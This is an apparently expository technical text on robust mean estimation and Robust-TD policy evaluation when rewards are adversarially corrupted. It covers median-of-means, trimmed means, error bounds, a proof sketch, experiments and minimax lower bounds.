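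Substituting the formula for L into the margin gives the theorem's two terms and a value for the constant. The contamination term is √(384ε) max{ψ, ρ}, which is 1.4 max{ψ, ρ} for ε = 0.005. An estimator that ignored the data and always returned 0 would be wrong by at most ψ, so with the proof's constants the bound is useful only for ε below 1/384. The theorem establishes how the error depends on ε, N and the mixing time, but the actual error is usually much smaller than the bound.

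### Why the buckets stop growing

As N grows, the logarithmic terms in L become negligible and L approaches 12εn, so the bucket size n/L approaches 1/(12ε). For ε = 0.005 this is about 16, regardless of the amount of data. More data therefore adds buckets, but the standard deviation of each bucket mean stays at about σ/4. The same happens in any version of median-of-means when false values make up a constant share of the data. Laforgue and colleagues point out that the number of buckets must then grow in proportion to the data, and the guarantee stops improving.

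With independent, normally distributed rewards, ε = 0.005 and buckets of 16, about 7.7% of the buckets contain a false reward. If the false rewards are all huge and positive, the median of all the bucket means is the 54th percentile of the clean means, which is 0.026σ above the true mean. With ε = 0.001, the buckets hold 83 rewards and the error is 0.012σ. Reducing ε by a factor of 5 thus reduces the error by a factor of about √5, as the theorem predicts.

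One could use larger buckets, but with fewer than 2εn of them, the false rewards could spoil half, so the bucket size cannot safely exceed 1/(2ε), which is 100 for ε = 0.005. A different estimator would not remove the error floor either, because some error of order √ε is unavoidable when only the variance is bounded.

The bucket size depends on the ε that the user enters, not on the true share of false rewards. A cautious user who enters too high a value gets small buckets. If rewards are skewed, the median of small-bucket means differs from the true mean, which makes the estimate less accurate even without an attack. The table gives the long-run estimate for two kinds of genuine, independent rewards, both with mean 1. One kind follows an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a tail of larger ones. The other is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0.

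| ε entered by the user | Long-run bucket size | Estimate, exponential rewards | Estimate, rare prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 833 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 83 | 0.996 | 1.20 |
| 0.005 | 16 | 0.979 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.918 | 0 |

The loss is modest for exponential rewards, about 1/(3M) with buckets of size M, but it can be total for the rare prize. With buckets of 16, 85% contain no prize, so the median of the bucket means is 0 and the estimator treats the genuine prizes as outliers. Data that are mostly zeros are common in policy evaluation even when rewards are not skewed, because a feature that is 0 in most states makes most of the products φ(s_t)r_t equal to 0.

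### How close median-of-means comes to the best possible

An estimator is *minimax optimal* for a class of distributions if no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error over that class, up to a constant factor. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) determines when median-of-means is minimax optimal. It assumes strong contamination of n independent samples.

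The argument does not need to count random corruptions, because replacing εn samples changes at most εn bucket means. The median after the attack must therefore lie within εn places of the original median in the sorted list of original bucket means, so it is enough to bound the quantiles of the clean bucket means near 1/2. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) similarly observes that an estimator must withstand more under the strong model, but the proofs can be simpler.

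For distributions with finite variance, de Juan and Mazuelas obtain an error of order

σ ( √(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε )

which is optimal. With enough data, they need only between 2εn and 2.5εn buckets, compared with 12εn for RUMEM, and they allow ε up to 0.4. For ε = 0.005 and 2.5εn buckets, the bucket size is 80 instead of 16. Their constant is large too, about 135 for this choice. They say that their aim was to find the optimal rates, not small constants.

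If the variance is infinite but the moment of order 1 + r is finite for some r between 0 and 1, the floor becomes ε^(r/(1+r)), which is again optimal. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.005, the floor is ε^(1/3) ≈ 0.17, compared with √ε ≈ 0.07 when the variance is finite. The same number of buckets works for every r, so the user does not need to know how heavy the tails are.

Median-of-means does less well when tails are light. With buckets of size M, false values spoil about a fraction εM of them. The clean bucket means have a spread of σ/√M, so the attack moves the median by about ε√M σ. Skewness adds an error of about σ/M. Larger buckets increase the error from the attack and reduce the error from skewness. The best M is about ε^(−2/3), where the two errors are equal, and the total error is then of order ε^(2/3).

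De Juan and Mazuelas prove that no number of buckets improves on an error floor of ε^(2/3) for all sub-exponential distributions, those whose tails are no heavier than an exponential's. Their counterexample is the exponential distribution with its sign reversed. In simulations with 10 million samples from a half-normal distribution, whose tails are lighter than an exponential's, none of the bucket numbers they tried improved on ε^(2/3) either. If the distribution is symmetric and has enough probability near its centre, skewness adds no error, and small buckets of fixed size lower the floor to ε, even for some heavy-tailed distributions such as Student's t with finite variance.

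The user has to choose the number of buckets in advance to suit one of these cases. If that number is optimal for finite variance, an adversary can force an error of order √ε even when the uncorrupted data are normally distributed.

### The trimmed mean

The main alternative is the trimmed mean, which in its classical form discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) analyses a variant that splits the data into two halves of N observations. It uses the first half to estimate a low and a high quantile, with a share of 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N cut off at each end. It then moves every value in the second half that lies outside this range to the nearer end, and averages that half. A false value can therefore still affect the average, but by no more than a value at the edge of the range.

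When the variance is finite, the trimmed mean has the same optimal error floor of √ε as median-of-means. Its floor is lower for lighter tails, without any change to its settings.

| Genuine data | Median-of-means | Trimmed mean | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite moment of order 1 + r, infinite variance | ε^(r/(1+r)) | not in the 2025 comparison | ε^(r/(1+r)) |
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε |
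| Sub-exponential | ε^(2/3) | ε log(1/ε) | at most ε log(1/ε) |
| Sub-Gaussian (tails no heavier than a normal distribution's) | ε^(2/3) | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Normal | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | ε |

The table omits constants, which can matter more than the powers at realistic values of ε. In one example, rewards are exponential with mean 1, and an adversary inserts huge negative values independently with probability ε. At ε = 0.005, the long-run estimate is almost the same with RUMEM's bucket size (0.954) as with Lugosi and Mendelson's trimming (0.956). At ε = 0.001, the estimates are 0.984 and 0.991, so the trimmed mean has a little over half the error.

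The trimmed mean also becomes less accurate when the user overestimates ε. Lugosi and Mendelson show that their bound still holds, but with the overestimate in place of the true share. If the user sets ε to 0.005 and nobody attacks, the estimate for exponential rewards is 0.961, worse than the 0.979 from buckets of 16. For the rare prize, the estimate is 0 because trimming removes the top 4% of values and the prizes make up only 1%.

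### Which part of the 2025 result was new

Earlier papers had shown that median-of-means is robust to adversarial corruption, although Maity and Mitra write that this robustness "appears to be new". In 2017, Lecué and Lerasle assumed nothing about the outliers and stated that an adversary might have designed them. They explained that the estimator remains acceptable if there are at least twice as many buckets as outliers. Minsker's *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators* (2018) extended a family of estimators that includes median-of-means to data in which an adversary corrupts a constant fraction. Maity and Mitra list Minsker's paper in their references, along with one by Lugosi and Mendelson that mentions both earlier results.

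The closest precedent is a 2020 paper by Laforgue and colleagues, which analysed the plain one-dimensional estimator with a share ε of arbitrary outliers, linked its assumption to Huber's model, and showed that the estimator can handle any share below one half. Their result already implies an upper bound of order √ε for independent data. With about 2.5εn buckets, it allows a failure probability δ as large as e^(−εn/4), and at that value it bounds the error by about 22σ√ε for large n. De Juan and Mazuelas object that these bounds apply only when n is at most log(2/δ)/ε, and so do not describe the floor, but a bound that holds with a very small failure probability also holds with a larger one. Their paper added the stronger adversary, the case of infinite variance and the lower bounds specific to median-of-means.

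Maity and Mitra describe their theorem as the first guarantee for data that are both Markovian and adversarially corrupted. The papers by Lecué and Lerasle, Laforgue and colleagues, Lugosi and Mendelson, and de Juan and Mazuelas all assume that the genuine data are independent, so none of them contains an earlier guarantee of this kind.

The new step combines subsampling and coupling with a robust estimator, which need not be the median. Once the kept observations agree with an independent sequence, any estimator that tolerates Huber contamination of independent data can replace the buckets. Using the trimmed mean would give RUMEM the lower floors for light-tailed data with the same dependence on the mixing time. The strong adversary of de Juan and Mazuelas is harder to handle, because it could aim its false rewards at the few observations that RUMEM keeps.

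## Robust-TD: median-of-means inside TD(0), with a threshold

Maity and Mitra presented Robust-TD at the AISTATS conference in 2025. It keeps the TD(0) update except for the reward term φ(s_t)r_t, which it replaces with an estimate of its long-run average b̄. The median-of-means filter RUMEM computes this estimate from all the rewards so far. If the estimate is implausibly large, the algorithm replaces it with zero. The mean squared error falls at nearly the same rate as for TD(0) on clean rewards, until it reaches a floor that is proportional to ε and does not depend on how large the false rewards are.

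### The algorithm

The user enters ε, the length of the run T, the mixing time τ_mix and two bounds on the genuine rewards: r̄ for the size of the mean reward in any state, and ρ for the standard deviation. The largest of r̄, ρ and 1 is σ₁. After observing s_t, s_{t+1} and the reward at step t, the algorithm does the following:

1. During a burn-in period of T̄ steps, it stores the observation and leaves θ at its starting value.
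2. After the burn-in, it applies RUMEM to each coordinate separately. For coordinate i, the data are the products [φ(s_k)]_i r_k from all steps k up to t, and the permitted failure probability is δ = 1/(KT²). The K answers form a vector b̂_t.
3. If ‖b̂_t‖ exceeds G_t + σ₁, it sets b̂_t to zero.
4. It updates θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α(A_tθ_t + b̂_t), with the same A_t as in TD(0).

The threshold contains

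G_t = C√K σ₁ ( √ε + 2 log(12KT³) √(τ_mix/t) )

where C is the constant in RUMEM's error bound. The step size is constant, α = 4 log T/(ω(1−γ)T).

For the machine from the earlier examples, with one feature per state, suppose the current estimates are 8 for "running" and 7 for "jammed", b̂_t is (0.81, 0) and the step size is 0.1. If the machine is jammed and then runs again, TD(0) raises the estimate for "jammed" from 7 to 7.02 and leaves the estimate for "running" unchanged. Robust-TD makes the same change and also raises the estimate for "running" by 0.081, although the machine was jammed at the start of the step. When the machine starts a step running, Robust-TD's update uses the same 0.081 in place of the latest reward times the step size. Over many steps, the two methods make the same average correction, apart from the error in b̂_t.

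The burn-in is needed because RUMEM's guarantee applies only with enough data. T̄ is proportional to τ_mix log²(KT), so it grows slowly with the length of the run, but the constants are large. For the machine with ε = 0.005 and a run of 10 million steps, RUMEM's condition first holds after about 4.9 million steps. A run ten times as long would need a burn-in of about 6 million steps.

### Why the filter works on products

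Maity and Mitra point out that filtering the rewards and multiplying by the features afterwards would estimate the wrong quantity, even though the adversary corrupts only rewards. It gives the average reward Σ π(s)R(s), while TD(0) needs Σ π(s)φ(s)R(s), which also depends on how rewards and features vary together. In the earlier example with states A and B, the features are 0.5 and 1 and the rewards are −1.4 and 2.6. The average reward is 0.6 and the average feature is 0.75, so the filtered update would use 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 in place of b̄ = 0.95. Even with no attack, θ would go to 3.79 instead of 8.

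Another option is to estimate R(s) separately for each state. If there are many states, however, the chain visits most of them only a few times, and median-of-means is not useful with so few observations. Maity and Mitra reject the option for a different reason, which is that the learner would have to store vectors as long as the number of states, and function approximation is meant to avoid that. This reason is weaker, since Robust-TD stores its whole history, which can exceed the number of states in a long run.

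For a problem with few states, however, filtering by state has an advantage. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, note that if genuine rewards have no noise, the median of the rewards observed in a state is exactly R(s) as long as most of them are genuine. The products φ(s)r vary from state to state even without noise, so filtering them leaves an error. For the machine, the products for the first coordinate are 1 when it runs and 0 when it is jammed, and their mean is 0.833. With ε set to 0.005, RUMEM's buckets each hold 16 products in the long run, and the median bucket mean is 13/16, or 0.8125. Without an attack, the value estimates are therefore 8.38 and 6.86 instead of 8.59 and 7.03. An adversary who inserts huge positive rewards raises the median to 14/16 and the estimates to 9.02 and 7.38, but making the false rewards even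 larger has no further effect.

### Why the algorithm needs a reset

RUMEM fails when false rewards fall into more than half of the buckets, and its estimate can then be arbitrarily wrong. Maity and Mitra choose δ so small that the probability of even one failure, over all K coordinates and all T steps, is at most 1/T. That is enough for a high-probability guarantee, but mean squared error also includes the rare failures, weighted by the square of their size. A failure that moves b̂_t by M can contribute up to M²/T to the mean squared error. If T and M are both a million, that contribution is a million, and the adversary can always choose a larger M.

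The reset limits the error when the filter fails. The true b̄ has length at most σ₁, because the features have length at most 1 and the mean rewards are at most r̄ in size. If the filter works, b̂_t is within G_t of b̄, so its length is at most G_t + σ₁ and the algorithm keeps it. If the filter fails and b̂_t is longer than G_t + σ₁, the algorithm replaces it with zero, which is at most σ₁ from b̄. If the filter fails but b̂_t is within the threshold, it is at most G_t + 2σ₁ from b̄. After the burn-in, the error in b̂_t is therefore never more than a constant times √K σ₁, and failures add at most about Kσ₁²/T to its mean square.

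A looser threshold lets larger failures through. A threshold of √T, for example, would let failures contribute a constant amount however long the run, and the 1/T rate would be lost. A threshold that is too tight causes errors even without an attack. Suppose the machine's rewards are in cents, so that it earns 100 per hour, but the user has entered r̄ = 1. Then b̄ has length 83, while the threshold is about 10 to 15. The algorithm therefore resets every accurate estimate to zero, which shrinks θ toward zero.

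Maity and Mitra call the design of the threshold "very delicate". The design is less delicate if the user can also change δ, which affects the number of buckets and the spacing of the data only logarithmically. In their 2025 paper on Q-learning, which estimates the values of the best policy instead of a fixed one, they replace σ₁ in the threshold with a power of t and make δ much smaller to compensate. This threshold eventually exceeds any fixed bound, so the user no longer has to know r̄ and ρ. They have not proved the same for Robust-TD.

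### What the theorem guarantees

Maity and Mitra's Theorem 3 assumes that the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, that it starts in its long-run distribution π and that T is large enough. It then bounds the expected squared error at the end of the run:

E‖θ_T − θ*‖² ≤ Õ( τσ²G/T ) + O( εσ₁²G ), with G = K/(ω²(1−γ)²)

Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, while O hides only constants. The factor G is unrelated to the threshold G_t. The mixing time τ is the larger of τ_mix and the number of steps after which the expected A_t is within α of Ā, whatever the starting state. The quantity σ is the largest of σ₁, ‖θ*‖ and ‖θ₀‖.

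The term with ε is the error floor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal when T is about τσ²/(εσ₁²), and more data beyond that hardly reduces the error. For the machine with ε = 0.005, that T is roughly 25,000 mixing times.

The bound is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size. For the machine, G is 7,200 and σ₁ is 1, so the floor on the squared error is 36, leaving out the unknown constant. That corresponds to an error of 6 in values of about 8. In the example above, the squared error under attack was 0.31.

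### How the proof works

Write d_t for ‖θ_t − θ*‖² and β for ω(1−γ). Expanding the square in the update gives four terms:

d_{t+1} = [ d_t + 2α(θ_t − θ*)ᵀḡ(θ_t) ] + α²‖A_tθ_t + b̂_t‖² + 2α(θ_t − θ*)ᵀ(A_t − Ā)θ_t + 2α(θ_t − θ*)ᵀ(b̂_t − b̄)

The bracket is the pull toward θ*, which is at most (1 − 2αβ)d_t. The squared length of the update is the usual noise of a stochastic method. The term with A_t − Ā is the bias from dependent data, or Markov bias. The term with b̂_t − b̄ is the adversarial bias. Mitra's recursion for ordinary TD(0) has only three terms, because there the reward and the transition come from the same observation and their deviations from the average go into one term.

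The two biases affect each other. An error in b̂_t moves θ, and θ_t multiplies A_t − Ā in the Markov bias, so false rewards can make that bias larger. The Markov bias in turn moves θ_t away from θ*, and this distance multiplies the error in b̂_t. In proofs for clean data, the bound on rewards controls these effects. Here the reset controls them by keeping ‖b̂_t‖ at most a constant times √K σ, so the parameter can move only a limited distance in τ steps, even when the filter has failed. The standard argument with θ_{t−τ} then bounds the Markov bias by about α²τ(d_t + Kσ²) in expectation.

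For the adversarial bias, Maity and Mitra use the inequality 2xy ≤ βx² + y²/β, which gives

2α(θ_t − θ*)ᵀ(b̂_t − b̄) ≤ αβd_t + (α/β)‖b̂_t − b̄‖²

This uses up half of the pull toward θ*. In return, the proof does not need b̂_t to be independent of θ_t, which it is not, since the algorithm computes both from the same history. RUMEM's guarantee and the reset together imply that the expected value of ‖b̂_t − b̄‖² is at most

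B_t = c ( ε + τ_mix log²(KT)/t ) Kσ₁²

for a constant c. If the step size is small enough, the four terms combine into

E d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αβ/2) E d_t + O(α²τKσ²) + αB_t/β

The floor comes from the part of B_t that does not shrink with t. At each step the pull removes αβ/2 times the current squared error, while contamination adds at most αcεKσ₁²/β. These are equal when the squared error is 2cεKσ₁²/β². The step size α cancels, so smaller steps do not lower the floor. Substituting the prescribed α into the remaining terms gives the part of the bound that falls as 1/T.

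### Comparison with TD(0)

We can compare the factors with those in Bhandari and colleagues' bound for a single trajectory and a constant step size. With a step size of order log T/(ω(1−γ)T), that bound also limits the squared error in θ.

| | TD(0), clean rewards | Robust-TD, contaminated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on time | τ/T | τ/T, with more logarithms |
| Dependence on features and discounting | 1/(ω²(1−γ)²) | 1/(ω²(1−γ)²) |
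| Number of features | no factor | K |
| Genuine rewards | below a fixed ceiling | bounded mean and variance |
| Projection of θ | needed here, but not in Mitra's proof | not needed |
| Error floor | none | εσ₁²K/(ω²(1−γ)²) |

In both cases, the term that falls as 1/T also contains ‖θ*‖², or the squared radius of a ball large enough to contain θ*. Bhandari and colleagues bound ‖θ*‖² above by 4r_max²/(ω(1−γ)³), so this term can include further powers of 1/ω and 1/(1−γ). Robust-TD's floor does not contain ‖θ*‖.

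The factor K appears to be an artefact of the proof. Maity and Mitra bound the second moment of each product [φ(s)]_i r by 2σ₁², using only the fact that no single coordinate of φ(s) exceeds 1. Adding up K coordinates then gives 2Kσ₁². But the squares of all K coordinates together add up to at most 1, so the K second moments sum to

Σ_s π(s)‖φ(s)‖² E[r²|s] ≤ r̄² + ρ² ≤ 2σ₁²

This calculation is not in their paper. Using it requires RUMEM's proof rather than the theorem as stated, because the theorem contains the largest value of each product's mean, while the proof needs only the variance. The number of buckets and the spacing of the data do not depend on the variance, so the rest of the argument is unchanged. The squared error of b̂_t is then of order εσ₁² plus a term that vanishes, so the floor no longer contains K. Also removing the factor √K from the threshold leaves K in the other term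 only inside logarithms.

Removing the factor of K matters because ω is small when there are many features. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/K. With 10 features, 1/ω² is at least 100, and the extra factor of K raises this to at least 1,000. How far 1/ω² can be reduced is a separate question, which concerns states that the chain rarely visits.

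Robust-TD also has a disadvantage that does not appear in the two bounds. In TD(0), the reward and the change in estimated value largely cancel at the solution, because their sum is the temporal difference. Robust-TD replaces the reward part with an average but leaves A_tθ_t unchanged, so they no longer cancel. For the machine, the mean squared length of the update at θ* is 0.23 for TD(0) and 0.37 for Robust-TD, even if b̂_t equals b̄ exactly. Adding 100 to every reward raises every value by 1,000 and makes the problem no harder, but while the mean squared length stays at 0.23 for TD(0), it rises to about 2,800 for Robust-TD.

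b̂_t also becomes less accurate, because σ₁ includes r̄. With 100 added to each reward, ε set to 0.005 and no attack, the long-run estimates are 1,004 for running and 1,026 for jammed. The true values are 1,009 and 1,007, so Robust-TD would rank the two states in the wrong order.

The learner can handle large rewards that vary little by choosing a typical reward c in advance, filtering the products φ(s)(r − c) instead of φ(s)r, and adding cφ(s_t) to each update unfiltered. The average update remains correct because the features are not corrupted. For the machine, setting c = 100 restores the accuracy of the original example.

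### What the user has to know

The guarantee depends on several quantities that a user would rarely know exactly.

| Quantity | Where it enters | If the figure is too low | If the figure is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | number of buckets, threshold | false rewards can reach half the buckets | buckets are small and the floor is higher |
| τ_mix | spacing of the data, burn-in, threshold | the filter treats dependent data as independent | the filter discards useful data |
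| r̄ and ρ | threshold | the algorithm may reset accurate estimates to zero | rare failures do more harm |
| C | threshold | as for r̄ and ρ | as for r̄ and ρ |
| ω | step size | steps are too large for the proof | the algorithm forgets its starting point more slowly |

The algorithm tolerates some error in ε. Under Huber contamination, false rewards reach half of the buckets only when their true share is about eight times the value the user entered. Maity and Mitra state that their Q-learning algorithm can use any upper bound on ε, and that the guarantee then holds with that bound in place of ε.

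The theorem establishes only that a suitable C exists, but computing the threshold requires a value for C. Following the constants through RUMEM's proof gives a C of about 70. For the machine with ε = 0.005, the threshold is then about 8 in the long run, roughly ten times the length of b̄, so the reset does not make a typical estimate more accurate.

Like Robust-TD, which requires knowing ω, Srikant and Ying's result for ordinary TD(0) requires knowing the curvature of the problem, which corresponds to ω here, because its step sizes depend on it. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) criticizes their result for this requirement.

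The step size, the threshold and δ all depend on the horizon T, and the guarantee applies only to θ_T. A user who wants to continue past T has to choose new settings. Robust-TD also has no counterpart to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's convergence theorem for ordinary TD(0).

The assumption that the chain starts in its long-run distribution is less restrictive. Bhandari and colleagues also make it, but explain that it only simplifies the formulas, because the analysis can begin once the chain is close to π. Clean transitions, however, are essential because the algorithm computes A_t from the observed states without any filter. An adversary who can falsify states can therefore change the update in a way that neither RUMEM nor the reset would detect.

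The proof requires ε to be at most 1/192, a condition missing from the theorem's statement and stricter than RUMEM's own limit of 1/48. Maity and Mitra bound the number of observations RUMEM requires by 96εN plus a logarithmic term, where N is the number available, and require 96εN to be at most N/2. A more careful count would allow values of ε closer to 1/48, but values above 1/48 would need a different rule for the number of buckets.

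### Memory and computing time

TD(0) stores only the K entries of θ and discards each observation after using it. Robust-TD stores the products from all past steps and filters them again at every step. It cannot store only the bucket means, because the number of buckets grows with the data and the algorithm has to regroup the products.

For the machine and a run of 10 million steps, RUMEM processes up to 68,000 products per coordinate each time it runs. Rerunning it at every step after the burn-in takes about 500 billion additions, whereas TD(0) takes a few operations per step. Much of this work is unnecessary because RUMEM keeps only about one product in 147, so its answer barely changes between one kept product and the next. A program that fixed this spacing in advance could store only the kept products and run the filter only when a new one arrived, cutting both memory and time by a factor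 of about 147.

A learner that already stores its history could instead average the matrices A_t over the run, apply the filter once at the end to obtain b̂, and solve Āθ + b̂ = 0 with the averaged matrix in place of Ā. This requires storing K² more numbers for the matrix. It has the same source of error in b̂ as Robust-TD but avoids the noise that Robust-TD's updates add. It gives no estimate until the end of the run, although Robust-TD has no guarantee before then either. Maity and Mitra do not compare the two methods.

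*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) reduces the resources needed for Q-learning by dividing the run into batches. The algorithm filters each batch once, makes a single update and then starts a new batch with empty data sets. It also clips an extreme estimate to the threshold instead of resetting it to zero.

### The experiments

Maity and Mitra tested Robust-TD on the same synthetic problem they had used to attack TD(0), with mean rewards between 0 and 5. The false signal was again 100/ε, and the step size was 0.1.

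In the first experiment, they added normally distributed noise with variance 1 to the rewards and varied ε. For each value, the squared error fell to a small range near zero. In the second, they fixed ε at 0.01 and set the noise variance to 1, 2.5 and 5. The error again settled near zero, at a level that depended on the variance. Both results agree with the theorem. By contrast, the error of ordinary TD(0) oscillated widely in the same problem at ε = 0.001.

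Maity and Mitra ran the experiments with settings outside the range their theorem covers. An ε of 0.01 is nearly twice the limit of 1/192. With 10 features of length at most 1, the proof requires a step size of at most about 0.006, one sixteenth of the value they used. Their description of the experiments omits the values of C, the burn-in and the number of buckets. With 10 features, ε = 0.001 and the prescribed settings, even a chain that mixes in one step would need a run of about 1.75 million steps before RUMEM's condition held. The experiments suggest that the method works well outside the range that the theory covers, but they do not test the theorem.

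The attack was also easy to detect. At ε = 0.01, the false signal is 10,000, while genuine rewards rarely exceed 12 even with the largest noise. Discarding every reward above 20 would have stopped the attack just as well, but Maity and Mitra did not compare Robust-TD with such a rule. They also did not vary the size of the false rewards while holding ε fixed, which would have tested whether that size matters. The noise was normally distributed, so the experiments do not show how the algorithm performs when genuine rewards are heavy-tailed and a fixed cutoff would discard some of them.

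## The error that no method can remove

The squared error of Robust-TD stops falling at a level proportional to ε. Maity and Mitra proved that every other method has such a limit if the learner knows only an upper bound on the variance of the genuine rewards. Their proof uses two problems with different true values, in which the adversary makes the observed rewards look identical.

### Two problems with the same observed rewards

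Both problems have a single state that always returns to itself. In the prize problem, the genuine reward is ρ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1−ε)) and otherwise 0. The penalty problem is the same except that the nonzero reward is −ρ/√ε. The variance of the genuine reward is less than ρ²/2 in both. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the prize is 10, and about one genuine reward in 396 is a prize.

The adversary falsifies a share ε of the rewards. In the prize problem, half of the false rewards are −ρ/√ε, a quarter are ρ/√ε and a quarter are 0. In the penalty problem, the adversary reverses these signs. For each reward value, the table adds the probability that it appears as a genuine reward to the probability that it appears as a false one.

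| Observed reward | Prize problem (genuine + false) | Penalty problem (genuine + false) | Total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ/√ε | ε/4 + ε/4 | 0 + ε/2 | ε/2 |
| 0 | (1 − 5ε/4) + ε/4 | (1 − 5ε/4) + ε/4 | 1 − ε |
| −ρ/√ε | 0 + ε/2 | ε/4 + ε/4 | ε/2 |

With ε = 0.01, the learner sees 10 in 0.5% of steps, −10 in 0.5% and 0 in the rest, whichever problem it faces. The true values are

V = ± ρ√ε / (4(1−ε)(1−γ))

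so they differ by at least ρ√ε/(2(1−γ)). For γ = 0.9 they are about 0.253 and −0.253. Since the data have the same distribution in both problems, so do the answers of any method. An answer of 0.2 is nearly right in the prize problem but wrong by 0.45 in the penalty problem. The safest answer is 0, which is wrong by 0.253 in both.

More data does not help the learner tell the two problems apart, because the rewards 10, 0 and −10 occur with the same frequencies in both. The learner would need other information, such as a sample of rewards that someone has checked. Maity and Mitra's theorem therefore states that, for any number of observations, in at least one of the problems the error exceeds ρ√ε/(8(1−γ)) with probability at least 1/2. This bound is 0.125 in the example. The same argument also works with 0.253, but they give up a factor of two to keep the proof simple.

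Other pairs of problems give a higher floor. In general, contamination can hide the difference between two distributions if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1−ε) (Chen, Gao and Ren, *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, 2015). The prize and penalty distributions are only a quarter of that distance apart. Suppose instead that in the prize problem one genuine reward in 99 is 10 and every false reward is −10, and that the signs are reversed in the penalty problem. In both problems, the learner then sees 10 in 1% of steps and −10 in another 1%, but the true values are 1.01 and −1.01. The variance of the genuine rewards is still no more than 1.

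In general, some error of

ρ√(ε/(1−2ε)) / (1−γ)

is unavoidable, and no pair of one-state problems with the same ε and variance limit gives a larger figure. (This calculation is in neither paper.) If the adversary always uses the same distribution, a learner with unlimited data that knows ε and ρ can achieve this error. It would find all the mean rewards compatible with the observed distribution and base its answer on the midpoint between the lowest and the highest. The error grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2, where false rewards become as common as genuine ones.

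### What the lower bound settles

Robust-TD's floor on the squared error is of order εσ₁²K/(ω²(1−γ)²), where σ₁ is the largest of 1, ρ and the bound r̄ on the mean rewards. The square of the lower bound is of order ερ²/(1−γ)². Both depend on ε and 1/(1−γ) in the same way, so no method can improve on Robust-TD's dependence on either.

Maity and Mitra conclude that the dependence on ρ is also tight, but this is true only if ρ is the largest of the three quantities in σ₁. If the genuine rewards have no noise, the lower bound is zero, but Robust-TD still has an error floor.

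The lower bound does not show how the error depends on ω or the number of features K, because both equal 1 in the example, where a single state has the feature 1. Maity and Mitra acknowledge that they have no lower bound to support the factor 1/ω². A small change to the example shows that one factor of 1/ω is unavoidable. If the state has a feature c smaller than 1, then ω = c², and θ must be 1/c times as large to give the same value. The error in θ is also 1/c times as large for the same error in the value, so the lower bound on the squared error in θ grows by a factor of 1/c² = 1/ω.

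The remaining factor of 1/ω is avoidable, at least with unlimited data and a finite number of states. Since Huber contamination falsifies the same share of rewards in every state, a learner that filters each state's rewards separately will eventually know every mean reward to within about ρ√ε. By the argument that limits a bounded attack on TD(0), errors of this size change the estimated values by at most about ρ√ε/(1−γ), in the norm that weights states by their frequencies. The squared error in θ is at most 1/ω times the square of that, or about

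ερ² / (ω(1−γ)²)

This matches the lower bound and contains neither K nor r̄. Maity and Mitra's paper does not include this comparison. For the machine, where ω = 1/6, a factor of 36 falls to 6. However, filtering by state is impractical when there are many states, and whether a method can reach the lower floor without such filtering is an open question.

Maity and Mitra used a similar pair of problems to show that Q-learning has an error floor of order ρ√ε/(1−γ), even if the learner observes every state and action at each step. Their 2026 paper on batching gives a method that matches this floor regardless of how rarely the data include a particular state and action.

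The lower bound also assumes independent data. Dependence between states need not raise the minimum error, since the argument above also applies to a single trajectory if the reward noise is independent over time. But dependence does affect how much data the learner needs to reach that minimum. Maity and Mitra leave lower bounds that account for this to future work.

### How the floor depends on the genuine rewards

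In a one-state problem, the value is the mean reward divided by 1−γ, so an estimate of the value also gives an estimate of the mean. Dividing any lower bound on the error of estimating a mean from contaminated data by 1−γ therefore gives a lower bound for policy evaluation.

The error that no method can remove depends on how much a share ε of the genuine rewards can contribute to the mean, because the learner cannot tell whether that share is genuine or corrupted. If the variance is at most ρ², a share ε can lie as far as ρ/√ε from the mean, so it can contribute up to ρ√ε. Lugosi and Mendelson show that √ε is the best possible rate in this case. Their example is a variable with the same three values and probabilities as the observed rewards in Maity and Mitra's proof.

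If the variance may be infinite but the moment of order 1 + p is at most ν, rare rewards can lie as far out as (ν/ε)^(1/(1+p)). The floor is then of order

ν^(1/(1+p)) ε^(p/(1+p))

*Minimax M-estimation under Adversarial Contamination* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proved this lower bound for strong contamination. It also holds under Huber contamination, because the prize and penalty problems still look the same with rare rewards of this larger size. As p approaches 0, reducing ε hardly lowers the floor.

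Heavier tails raise the error floor, but they don't necessarily lower the share of false data that an estimator can tolerate. De Juan and Mazuelas proved a limit of 40% for median-of-means, and it is the same for every p between 0 and 1. Bhatt and colleagues say that heavier tails lower the tolerable share for any estimator, but the limits they calculate, such as 36% for finite variance and 26% for p = 0.5, are for their own estimator.

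The minimum error is smaller when rewards have light tails. If the rewards are sub-Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a fraction ε of them can lie only about σ√log(1/ε) from the mean, which gives a minimum error of order ε√log(1/ε). Lugosi and Mendelson note that for some sub-Gaussian distributions, an error of this size is unavoidable.

For normal rewards the bound has no logarithm, and Chen, Gao and Ren give a lower bound of order ε² for the squared error. When σ is known and ε = 0.01, the adversary can hide a shift of 0.025σ in the whole distribution, so an error of about 0.013σ is unavoidable. With unlimited data, the ordinary median has exactly this worst-case error.

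The next table leaves out constants and sets the relevant moment or standard deviation to 1. Dividing by 1−γ gives the floor for values.

| What the learner knows about genuine rewards | Floor for the mean reward | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of order 1.5 is finite | ε^(1/3) | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| Variance is finite | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Tails are sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.0003 |
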